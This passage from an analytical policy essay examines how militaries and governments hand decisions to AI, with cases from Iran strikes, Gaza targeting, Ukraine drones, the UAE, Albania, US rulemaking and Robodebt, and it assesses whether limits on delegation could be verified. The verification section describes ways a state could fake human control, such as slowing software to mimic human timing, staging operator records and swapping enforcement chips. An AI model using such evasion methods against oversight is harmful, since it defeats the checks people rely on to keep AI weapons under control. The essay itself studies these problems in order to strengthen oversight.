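Neither the president nor Anthropic had as much control over the military's use of Claude as they claimed. Trump ordered the military to stop using Claude only hours before the attack on Iran, and Central Command used it in the attack anyway, because removing it from the Pentagon's systems would take months. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* also describes Claude as central to Maven. The president had formal authority over the military's use of Claude, but he could not stop it that week without disrupting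 a war. Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets, according to Amnesty International USA. A company can't enforce the limits in its contract on a classified network that it does not see.

The Pentagon responded by finding more suppliers. On 1 May it raised the number of companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, and Emil Michael, the official in charge of its technology, said the Pentagon would never again depend on a single model. This reduces any one company's power over the military. It also gives the Pentagon more models to test, and different models gave markedly different advice in the simulated crises described earlier. Kane and Chaudhry observe that the Pentagon's capacity to evaluate models has not grown to match.

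### Israel's target lists in Gaza

Israel used AI to produce targets on a large scale before the United States did. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in the magazine +972 that a system named Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds checking a name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although the army knew from a sample that about one name in ten was wrong.

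At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. An error rate of one in ten would put about 3,700 people on the list by mistake. The Israeli army disputed the account, saying that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources and that analysts must examine each target independently. If the officers were right, the required examinations hardly took place, and this is a clearer case of lost effective control than anything known about Iran.

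Fear of a faster rival explains little of this. Hamas had no comparable software, and Israel was not at risk of losing a contest in decision speed. The officers described pressure from commanders for more targets every day, and a willingness after the attack of 7 October 2023 to accept many more civilian deaths. The case shows that an army at war can hand over decisions to AI on a large scale for internal reasons, which an agreement with a rival would not address.

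### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both sides can see the results of their competition within weeks. Pilots steer small attack drones by radio, and the enemy jams the signal, often in the last few hundred metres when the drone flies low. Engineers on both sides therefore added software that steers the drone over this final stretch. The pilot locks on to a vehicle on the screen, and the drone flies itself into the target even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

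The software here has limited authority, because a person picks the target seconds before the link is lost, as a soldier does before firing a guided anti-tank missile. After that, the pilot cannot call the drone back if a civilian car pulls alongside, and the software might lock on to the wrong object. A drone that searches an area and chooses its own target would be a larger step. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could do this, but it is unclear how often or how well it does so.

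The war in Ukraine is the best evidence so far that rivalry can push armies to delegate decisions to software. Jamming disrupts the radio link between pilot and drone, so the side that insists on human control to the end is at a disadvantage. Each improvement in jamming makes autonomy more attractive. Both armies have also found an alternative in drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed, so the pilot keeps control all the way to the target. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but it solves much of the same problem without delegation.

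### China's interest in AI and its fear of losing command

Chinese military writers expect "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI contributes to everything from reconnaissance to command, and the government described it as on the horizon in its 2019 defence white paper. The armed forces have been buying AI to prepare for it. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted more than 2,800 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024. In 2025 Reuters reported on military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. It also reported that a university team said its DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners.

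These sources are better evidence of what the military wants to buy than of what it lets software decide. A contract for a planning assistant looks the same whether a general studies the software's advice or approves it without review. The 48-second claim comes from developers with a product to promote, and China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its armed forces have little recent combat experience to check such a system against.

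China has a reason other than speed to delegate military decisions to AI. For about a decade, official commentary has included complaints that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Software might make up for these weaknesses, and it might let leaders in Beijing direct distant units without relying on those officers. This matches the incentive of greater control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

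The same concern with control can also make China hesitate to delegate military decisions to AI. The Communist Party treats its command of the armed forces as a foundation of its rule, and a system that acts on its own reasoning fits poorly in an army organised around political obedience. In a 2024 study of Chinese defence journals, Sam Bresnick of the Georgetown centre found experts who doubted that AI was reliable enough for combat and who worried that it could escalate a conflict against their leaders' wishes. American planners who assume that China will delegate without hesitation, and cite this as one of the main reasons to move quickly, are therefore probably overestimating the danger. Chinese planners have better grounds for the same fear about the United States, because the Pentagon openly prefers speed to caution in its strategy.

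## AI in public administration and economic competition

Civil ministries also hand work to AI, although they don't face attacks that demand an almost immediate response. If they delegate as readily as armies do, fear of a faster enemy can't fully explain why governments hand work to AI. The United Arab Emirates, Albania and the United States have announced some of the most ambitious uses of AI in civil government. Officials in all three have kept formal control, and they usually say they are adopting AI for speed, savings or honest administration.

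### The Emirati plan for half of government

In April 2025 the Emirati cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to write and revise laws with the help of AI. Its system would connect federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, track each law's effects and suggest amendments. The government expected lawmaking to become up to 70 per cent faster.

The plan now covers much more than lawmaking. By August 2026 the government aimed to move half of its operations, services and tasks to AI agents within two years, according to Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026). If decisions moved to AI as fast as tasks, the shift over two years would be about as large as that from the first three reforms in the earlier example of ten. In September the government introduced an AI adviser to the cabinet, which Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid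 unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026) presents as a way to make decisions faster and more accurate. These targets and launches do not show how often ministers follow the adviser or how many cases officials still decide themselves.

A general legal basis followed on 8 December, when the cabinet issued a decree-law on AI in federal bodies. According to Al Amir's *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (2026), federal bodies may use AI in making decisions without amendments to the separate laws that govern their work. AI may support analysis and make recommendations, but it may not exercise discretionary powers, and responsibility stays with the authority in charge. People must be told if AI played a substantive part in a decision that has legal consequences for them, and they keep their existing rights to object and appeal.

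How much AI could decide depends on what counts as discretion. An official uses discretion when refusing a licence "in the public interest", but applies a rule when renewing one because the fee has arrived and the applicant has no convictions. AI could presumably take over such rule-based decisions. A ministry could then give AI more decisions without breaching the decree-law by replacing judgement with written criteria, one type of licence at a time.

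The required oversight is also flexible. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) reports that AI-generated decisions need human review, but Al Amir describes oversight proportionate to the risks and the system's autonomy. For example, an official might have to approve every refusal of a residence permit but only look at monthly totals for parking permits. The cabinet will write the detailed regulations, so it will largely decide how much review its own ministries need.

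Officials can overrule the software and ministers can overrule officials, but there are few checks outside the executive. The Federal National Council, the country's consultative assembly, can debate federal laws but cannot block them. If the cabinet came to depend on its AI adviser, no elected parliament could reject the resulting laws.

Foreign competition plays some part here. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) gives the aim in its title, and a government can only be the fastest by comparison with others. But the competition is for prestige, investment and skilled migrants. If another country processed permits faster, the Emirates would lose some business, and its ministers would have plenty of time to respond.

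### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's government introduced Diella in January 2025 as a chatbot on its public services website. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that the president's list of 16 cabinet members did not include Diella and that the constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. A decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had any real part in decisions.

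Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of two presidential decrees. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints the decision in full. The judges held that the use of AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. They also held that they could not review the decrees, partly because Diella, the "virtual minister", did not legally hold a constitutional office.

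The ruling protects formal control, but it does not settle how much the software will influence decisions in practice. In a speech reproduced in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said work was ready to start on a new procurement system. Diella would keep a file on every business, drawn from more than 40 public registers, and would oversee how technical specifications are written, price limits are set and bids are evaluated. The agency's summary adds that humans will still make the decisions.

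Those preparatory steps can determine who wins. If the specification for a hospital's ambulances requires an engine size that only one dealer stocks, an official who compares the bids fairly will still choose that dealer. Diella's influence would depend less on who signs the contract than on whether officials could recognise a specification that favours one bidder and had time to rewrite it.

Whoever maintains the software could slant it too. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials of the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. By August 2026 nobody had been indicted, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. Still, the allegations concern the kind of corruption Diella is meant to prevent. For now, the larger danger in Albania is probably that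 a few people could control procurement through the software while everyone else regards it as neutral.

The timetable is uncertain. The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by autumn next year, according to the same agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, while Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reports a start this autumn. Rama's figures suggest that older reforms did much to open procurement to competition. He said that procedures without open competition fell from 31 per cent of the total in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year, before Diella had evaluated any bids.

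The pressure on Albania to use AI in government comes from its bid to join the European Union by 2030, for which it needs to show progress against corruption, rather than from competition with another state over AI ministers. Joining would also bring Albania under the EU's AI Act, which sets rules for AI in sensitive public decisions, so in this case pressure from abroad favours more oversight as well as more AI.

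### Writing and cutting American regulations

American agencies make rules under powers that Congress gives them. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires them to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and explain their final decision. Repealing a rule takes the same steps. A White House office reviews important rules, and courts can strike down a rule or a repeal that the agency has not properly justified. AI has no legal status in this process, and the agency is responsible for anything AI drafts.

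In July 2025 the Washington Post described slides from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The team had an AI tool to identify which of about 200,000 federal regulations were not required by statute, and it aimed to eliminate half of those 200,000 by January 2026. The housing department had reportedly used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks, and the consumer finance regulator had reportedly used it to write all its repeals. A housing department employee told the newspaper that the tool had made mistakes in reading the law.

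At that pace the housing department handled about 108 sections each working day. Five lawyers doing nothing else could have given each section 22 minutes. That may be enough time to confirm that a form is obsolete, but a lawyer would struggle to find out which tenants and landlords rely on a rule or how a court has interpreted it.

Most federal regulations were still in force at the end of January 2026. By then the cost-cutting team no longer existed as a central body, according to the head of the government's personnel office. Repealing a rule still required notice, comments and written reasons, which slowed the process. But the government can loosen these requirements. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to repeal rules they considered unlawful without taking comments, wherever the law allowed an exception.

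ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Staff heard that the model could produce a draft in 20 minutes, and the department hoped to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that they did not need perfect or even very good rules. "We want good enough," he said. The department had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule.

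Whoever writes a draft need not control the final rule, because the lawyers who edit the draft can change every line. However, ProPublica also found that the department had lost more than 100 lawyers since Trump's return to office. If those who remain must check more drafts in less time, they face the same problem as the overloaded reviewer described earlier. Public comments offer a second check from people who know how an airport or a pipeline works, if somebody at the agency reads them. If the agency also uses AI to summarise the comments and draft the replies, its staff may never see an objection that should have changed the rule.

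In these cases, officials wanted fewer regulations and quicker procedures, and they would have wanted both without a foreign rival. The administration argues that lighter regulation helps the United States compete, which is a reason to cut rules but not a reason to let software choose which ones.

### A schedule for loosening review

Unlike most governments, Utah has published a plan for reducing human review of an AI system. Becker's Hospital Review reported that in a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It may choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

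Utah has allowed a company's software to decide what patients put on their skin. This is state-licensed medicine, not a delegated decision of government, but the stages closely match the degrees of delegation set out at the start. The system begins with a human in the loop and ends with people seeing most decisions only in aggregate.

The early stages produce useful but limited evidence. If the physician found no serious mistake in the first 500 cases, the state could be 95 per cent confident that the rate of serious mistakes was below about 0.6 per cent, as long as later patients resembled those 500. The weekly sample provides weaker evidence. Suppose the system issued 1,000 prescriptions a week, an update raised its error rate to 1 per cent, and the physician checked 20 cases chosen at random each week. The physician would have about an 18 per cent chance of finding a mistake in any one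 week, and would take between five and six weeks on average to find the first one. By then the system would have issued about 55 wrong prescriptions.

For an acne cream, that may be a reasonable trade-off for cheaper treatment. A benefits office that copied the schedule for loosening review could get a worse result, because a wrong refusal can leave someone unable to pay their rent. The office could reduce the risk by returning to full review after every software update, or whenever the sample turned up a mistake. Without a plan for tightening review again, a government's safeguard would be incomplete.

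### Two systems that governments stopped

Australia and the Netherlands both ran automated systems that harmed many people, and both eventually stopped using them. The systems were much simpler than today's AI, but these cases are the best available evidence on whether governments can take back decisions they have automated.

From 2015 Australia's welfare agency looked for overpaid benefits by comparing its records with people's annual incomes at the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the scheme, later known as Robodebt, often divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and properly claimed A$500 a fortnight for the second half. The scheme would credit her with A$1,000 of earnings in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.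 If that income would have cancelled her benefit, she would receive a demand for A$6,500 and have to find old payslips to disprove it. The agency had also removed most human checks, and the number of cases it produced rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority forced tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare benefits, often over small errors or an unfounded suspicion of fraud. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose applications for closer inspection. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials inspected the selected applications by hand, but had no information from the model about why it had selected them. The software was only part of the cause. The authority also interpreted the law so strictly that a parent who could not prove a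 small payment might have to repay a whole year's benefit.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Automated system introduced | 2015 | 2013 |
| Critical report by the ombudsman | April 2017 | August 2017 |
| Practice or model stopped | November 2019 | 2020 |
| Main official inquiry reported | July 2023 | December 2020 |

Australia therefore took more than four years to stop, and the Netherlands about seven. In both countries, at least two of those years came after the ombudsman's report. Repairing the damage took even longer. According to a 2021 court settlement, the Australian government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.8 billion from some 433,000 people. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, and officials were still processing families' compensation claims years later.

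Several things made reversal possible. The victims knew they had been affected because they received letters demanding money. They also had payslips and receipts from outside the system, which a lawyer could use to show that a debt was wrong. Ombudsmen, journalists and members of parliament could investigate, and courts could rule against the government. Australia gave up income averaging when it was about to lose a Federal Court case brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato. Both governments could also stop without shutting down the rest of the welfare system or giving a foreign rival an advantage.

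Both governments could still have stopped. Australia's royal commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would be unlawful without new legislation. Officials went ahead, and ministers defended the results. The government controlled the software that harmed its citizens, and it did not want to hear that it was wrong. Both governments acted for domestic reasons. Australia wanted budget savings, and Dutch politicians wanted a crackdown after a benefit fraud by Bulgarian gangs became public in 2013.

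The precedents are encouraging, but newer systems may be harder to withdraw. Anyone could check the Australian formula with a calculator, while a language model's decision may depend on many details of a case in ways that no one can reliably explain. If dozens of agencies ran their services through the same AI platform, a court that stopped one faulty system might interrupt many others.

The Emirati ban on AI exercising discretion would not have prevented Robodebt, which applied a fixed but wrong rule to every case and exercised no discretion. Notice and a right of appeal would have helped more, though Australians had appeal rights throughout. Tribunal members ruled against individual debts in 2017, and the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. An appeal reverses only one decision, so someone with authority over the whole system has to act on the problems that appeals reveal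 if the system is to be stopped.

### Competing for investment and growth

Economic rivalry could push governments towards AI in two ways. A government may relax its oversight of AI to attract companies that could build elsewhere, or it may automate its own offices because a rival's economy seems to benefit from similar automation. Both can happen between friendly countries. For example, two countries that want the same data centre can each offer lighter rules until both have less oversight than they wanted.

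This reasoning is common in national strategies. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, called for faster adoption of AI across the federal government and proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of the same year proposed that regulators report annually on how they had supported growth through AI. China's "AI Plus" policy set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 in key fields, including public governance. The Emirates recruits companies directly, and The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) describes the latest group to join its government programme.

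As with the Pentagon's AI strategy, the stated reasons may not be the real ones. Adoption targets are also a poor measure of oversight, because an office can use AI to write every letter while officials still make every decision.

The European Union offers a more direct test because it had strict rules to relax. Its AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that authorities use to decide who gets essential public benefits. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for these systems from August 2026 until as late as December 2027. One reason was competitiveness, but another was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, so the proposal is only partial evidence that competition is weakening oversight.

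In 2026 the European debate was mostly about money and computing power. Xinhua reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, at a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November, described plans for seven AI "gigafactories" costing about €30 billion and said Europe needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty. Later that month, EUbusiness reported that the EU's special envoy for industrial AI had warned of Europe falling further behind and had proposed raising its share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent by 2030. Governments can build computing centres without taking decisions away from officials, and more European computing capacity might even reduce foreign suppliers' control over European ministries.

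Economic competition also works slowly. If lighter oversight raised a country's growth rate from 2 per cent to 2.5 per cent a year, its economy would be about 5 per cent larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. A more cautious rival would have time to see whether the gain was real and whether the lighter rules had caused a scandal like Robodebt. In the missile case, the slower side might not survive its first mistake. Fear of falling behind economically is therefore a weaker reason to give up control. But it can last for decades, and a larger economy can eventually fund a larger army.

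Competition can also improve oversight. Companies often prefer clear rules to the risk that a court will cancel their contract, and citizens use digital services more when they trust them. The Emirates, one of the most eager competitors for AI investment, adopted its decree-law while expanding its programme. Governments are most tempted to loosen rules when the gains go to investors who could move elsewhere and the harm falls on people who cannot leave, such as welfare claimants.

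### Whether slow adoption protects control

Most governments are slow to change how they work, which might make this risk seem less urgent. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change will determine how fast AI transforms society, more than progress in AI itself. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But a new medicine still needs clinical trials, however quickly AI discovers it, and institutions provide stability while society adapts. An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that in many fields the use of AI trails its invention by decades, largely because of safety concerns.

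The American plan to cut half of all regulations supports the view that governments cannot quickly hand their decisions to AI. Software could sort the rules in weeks, but repealing them still required public notices, written reasons and people to do the work. In Albania, the procurement system for the virtual minister was still unbuilt a year after Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed it.

Governments may delegate decisions to AI sooner than they benefit from doing so. A ministry might need ten years to reorganise itself so that AI improves its decisions, but it could start approving AI recommendations without reading them tomorrow, with the same forms and staff. The procedures that slow reform also differ between countries. The Emirati decree-law removed the need to amend each agency's own law before the agency uses AI, avoiding a delay that another country might face dozens of times.

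Slow adoption only delays the loss of control unless governments also take decisions back. In the earlier example, each reform moved a fifth of officials' remaining decisions to AI, and officials held 11 per cent of decisions after ten reforms. If each reform moved only a tenth, they would hold 35 per cent after ten reforms, but their share would still fall to 11 per cent after about twenty-one.

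If, before each reform, the government also reclaims a tenth of what it has delegated, officials' share levels off at about 47 per cent with these slower reforms, compared with 29 per cent in the earlier example. Slow adoption then makes a lasting difference, because reclaiming can offset new delegation while officials still hold a larger share.

Kapoor and colleagues write that slowing the pace can gain valuable time, but that defending the status quo as a goal hinders progress. They want institutions to reform and society to become more resilient. For a ministry, this could mean training staff to work without the software, rehearsing a return to manual procedures, and writing contracts that let it change suppliers. If it merely postponed its AI programme while its experienced staff retired, it would start later with fewer people able to check the results.

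They also describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. A government office can verify whether software added up a benefit claim correctly, but it may take ten years to learn whether a new pension law was wise. Delegating only verifiable work would protect much of what matters in government, but ministers may find AI advice most attractive on open-ended questions, where their own staff disagree and nobody can quickly prove the software wrong.

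Slow change can also be harder to notice. Robodebt drew complaints within months of its expansion in 2016, when the agency began sending thousands of demands a week and recipients could compare their letters. An agency that automated a few hundred more cases each year might make the same mistakes without angering enough people at once to force an inquiry.

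## Whether limits on delegation could be checked

Suppose two rival navies agree that a person must approve every shot their drones fire. Each would want to check the other, because each could gain by cheating in a crisis. *AI Verification* (2021), a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes a test for such checks from the arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who said a state should detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". A limit on delegation is hard to check by this standard, because a weapon looks the same from outside whether a person or software decides to fire.

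Altmann (2024) explains in *Verification Is Possible* that inspecting a weapon would not help much, because the same drone can attack under human or computer control, depending on its software. Armed forces would be very unlikely to let a rival read that software, and even if they did, they could load a different version after the inspectors left. Government offices pose the same problem, because a visitor would see officials at their desks whether or not they read what they approve.

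Inspectors have used instruments to tell lookalike weapons apart, but no instrument can yet detect in a similar way whether a person or a program makes a decision. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors distinguished them by measuring neutrons from the warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

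### The dead zone

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) why states can control some technologies by treaty and not others. An inspector has to learn enough to detect cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology determine how hard this is.

One factor is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert civilian versions into weapons. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look like civilian ones.

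The other is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. For example, an inspector checking a civilian drone factory for armed models may also learn how the country would produce drones in a war and how its best commercial power systems work.

Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 weapon technologies:

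| | Military use easy to tell apart | Military use hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles in silos: the best prospects for agreement | Nuclear material: states accept intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships, aircraft and tanks: states rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites: almost no agreements |

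Arms control falls into a "dead zone" when checking compliance requires close inspection and close inspection reveals too much. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that inspections might disclose sensitive information. Three years later it signed a missile treaty with the Soviet Union that allowed highly intrusive inspections. Hostility between the superpowers therefore can't fully explain why they never reached an agreement on anti-satellite weapons.

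Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone too. Inspectors would have to examine a system's code to find signs of military use, and AI is spreading through so many weapons and products that access to one system could reveal how others work.

However, their theory does not fit delegation exactly. A limit on delegation has to separate a person's decision from a program's, and both may occur inside the same military system. The limit could also cover a single decision, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons, instead of AI as a whole. A nuclear launch system has few uses, so inspecting it should reveal little about a country's tanks or factories. But it would reveal how the country orders retaliation, and a rival could use that knowledge to prevent the retaliation. The system may therefore be too secret to inspect, even though it has few uses.

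For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do instead of what they possess. They acknowledge that a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a drone that strays too close to a ship, but not for a nuclear launch.

### A cartel of states and firms

Vaynman and Volpe later proposed, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that governments could keep some weapons out of the dead zone by building military technology differently so that it is easier to recognise. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles to hardened underground silos, while the space rockets still stood above ground.

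One proposal is for leading states and AI companies to form a cartel that would deliberately make military AI distinguishable from other AI. Military AI would carry a cryptographic watermark, run on special chips or isolated networks, and explain its decisions in terms people can follow. Members would audit each other's systems and supply military AI only to countries that adopted the same standards.

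Companies might join the cartel because firms outside it could lose access to governments, which are large customers. American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

Vaynman and Volpe say that the cartel could work only if cheating brought no large or lasting advantage and membership did not expose companies' secrets. Cheating may bring such an advantage where speed decides a battle, because a navy that removed human approval for one night might win before anyone noticed. A watermark would identify a system as military but would not show whether a person approves its decisions, and a state could leave the mark off a secret system.

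Commercial incentives do not always favour restraint either. When Anthropic insisted on limits to the military use of Claude, the Pentagon punished the company and found other suppliers. A cartel would need its largest customers to want the standards.

### Four kinds of limit

Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the US Air Force, doubts that any workable agreement is possible. He does not know how to separate acceptable autonomous weapons from forbidden ones, as Kendall (2026) writes in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, since even a defensive system can shoot down an airliner. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, agree that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but think that states could control specific uses. The prospects vary a great deal with what the agreement limits:

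| Limit | What a rival could see | What a state could fake | Cost of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: no automated nuclear launch | Doctrine and exercises, and perhaps intercepted orders | An officer who approves whatever the software proposes | Very high |
| Procedure: two people approve each strike | Reaction times, wreckage and later records | Approvals without any checking | Moderate after the battle |
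| System feature: an enforced delay | Timing in exercises and combat | A delay that the state can switch off | High if inspectors read the code |
| Deployment area: no armed drones near a strait | Most drones, by radar and satellite | Drones hidden on cargo ships | Low |

A ban on automated nuclear launch addresses the gravest danger, but a violation might go undetected until missiles were launched. Even an inspector in the command bunker could confirm only that an officer was present, not that the officer had effective control.

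Conventional attacks leave more evidence. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person and swarms too large for human operators. If investigators recover a drone that can't receive commands, it very probably acted alone. But a sophisticated drone may encrypt its data or destroy itself, and a large group may be following routes that people programmed in advance.

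A state that was cheating could also slow its software down. If a program waited forty seconds before each shot, its timing would look human. The state would lose the advantage of faster reactions while the pause was in place, but it could remove the pause when a war began.

ICRAC (2018), a group of experts who campaign for robot arms control, proposes that where a person has time to react, a defensive system must wait for a human decision until safety makes an automatic response imperative. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends that staff be able to reject the software's output without disrupting their work, and to see which model and data produced it. It also recommends that difficult cases go to more senior people and that no output be able to trigger an attack directly. A government has reason to adopt these measures even if no rival can check them, because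 they help it control its own forces.

Limits on where weapons may operate are the easiest to check. They can give people time to decide, though they don't determine whether a person or an AI makes the decision. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour takes 20 minutes to cross a 50-kilometre gap, but a cruise missile at 900 kilometres an hour takes just over three. Geographical limits have precedents, such as the Korean armistice, under which inspectors counted weapons only at designated ports of entry. States could also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), numerous arms control agreements include this provision.

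### Records that a state cannot alter later

Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud have proposed checking human control after each attack. Their method uses a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code.

During an attack, the control station would record what the operator saw, the commands they gave and a video of their hands on the controls. The weapon would record when it fired. The state would keep both records and give only their codes to an international organisation. The weapon would also store the control station's code, which would show that it had a working link to the station.

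Months later, when the records no longer had military value, the organisation would ask to see some of them. It would recalculate their codes and compare them with the codes it already held. If they matched, the state had not changed those records since the first calculation.

Inspectors could monitor a large number of attacks by examining a random sample. Suppose a state made 1,000 drone attacks in a year and let software decide 50 of them. If inspectors examined 60 attacks at random, they would have about a 96 per cent chance of selecting at least one of the 50.

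That calculation assumes the state records every attack honestly. A hash can show that a record has not changed, but not that it was accurate. The state could film an operator pretending to decide, or leave an attack out of the records. Altmann says researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

The delay is also a weakness, because a check that comes a year later fails Nitze's test in a short war, and slow detection made cheating more attractive in the repeated game. A treaty would also have to state whether software may finish an attack that a person began, since jamming cuts the radio link to many Ukrainian and Russian drones just before impact.

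Records kept honestly could provide evidence about whether a person had effective control, not just whether one was present. For example, they would show if an officer approved a target after 20 seconds with only the software's summary on the screen. Inspecting the weapon could not provide this evidence.

Civilian offices could keep similar records. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) tests software that keeps a durable record of an AI decision, including the policy applied and the evidence used. No outside witness holds copies, so for now the system would suit an auditor better than a distrustful foreign government.

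### Proof from chips and data centres

Most recent technical work on verification concerns large computing centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. Many of the technical parts do not exist yet or have not faced a determined attacker.

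This scheme covers thousands of chips running for months. It could help check an agreement on training powerful models, but it would miss a drone that runs on a single chip or a ministry that uses a few servers.

Other projects supply parts of the scheme. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures all traffic into and out of a computing cluster for later checking. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a checker who knows the model, software and hardware settings can reproduce a language model's output exactly, even on a different generation of chip. A state could then no longer dismiss a mismatch as random noise.

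A protected area of a computer chip can also certify which model produced an output. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says such proof still needs research before governments can rely on it. The more cautious assessment is the better guide for a treaty, because a hostile state would attack the system harder than a regulated company would.

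Even perfect proof of this kind would show which model made a recommendation, but not what the officer did with it. Staff know whether anyone reads the recommendations, so whistleblowers and interviews, which need no new technology, may be more useful here than any device. These methods would probably work better in a benefits ministry with thousands of employees than in a nuclear bunker with a few carefully chosen officers.

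*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers putting special chips in weapons, so that a state could prove that its drones require a human in the loop. If the chip only reported on the drone, the state could stop the reports and break its promise at any time. A chip that enforced the rule would be a stronger safeguard, but the state might replace it with an ordinary one when war began. The paper calls the idea "quite speculative".

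Inspectors could test a sample of new chips for tampering. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered chips, but only a 5 per cent chance of catching a batch of 50, which might be enough for a surprise attack.

### Rules that need little checking

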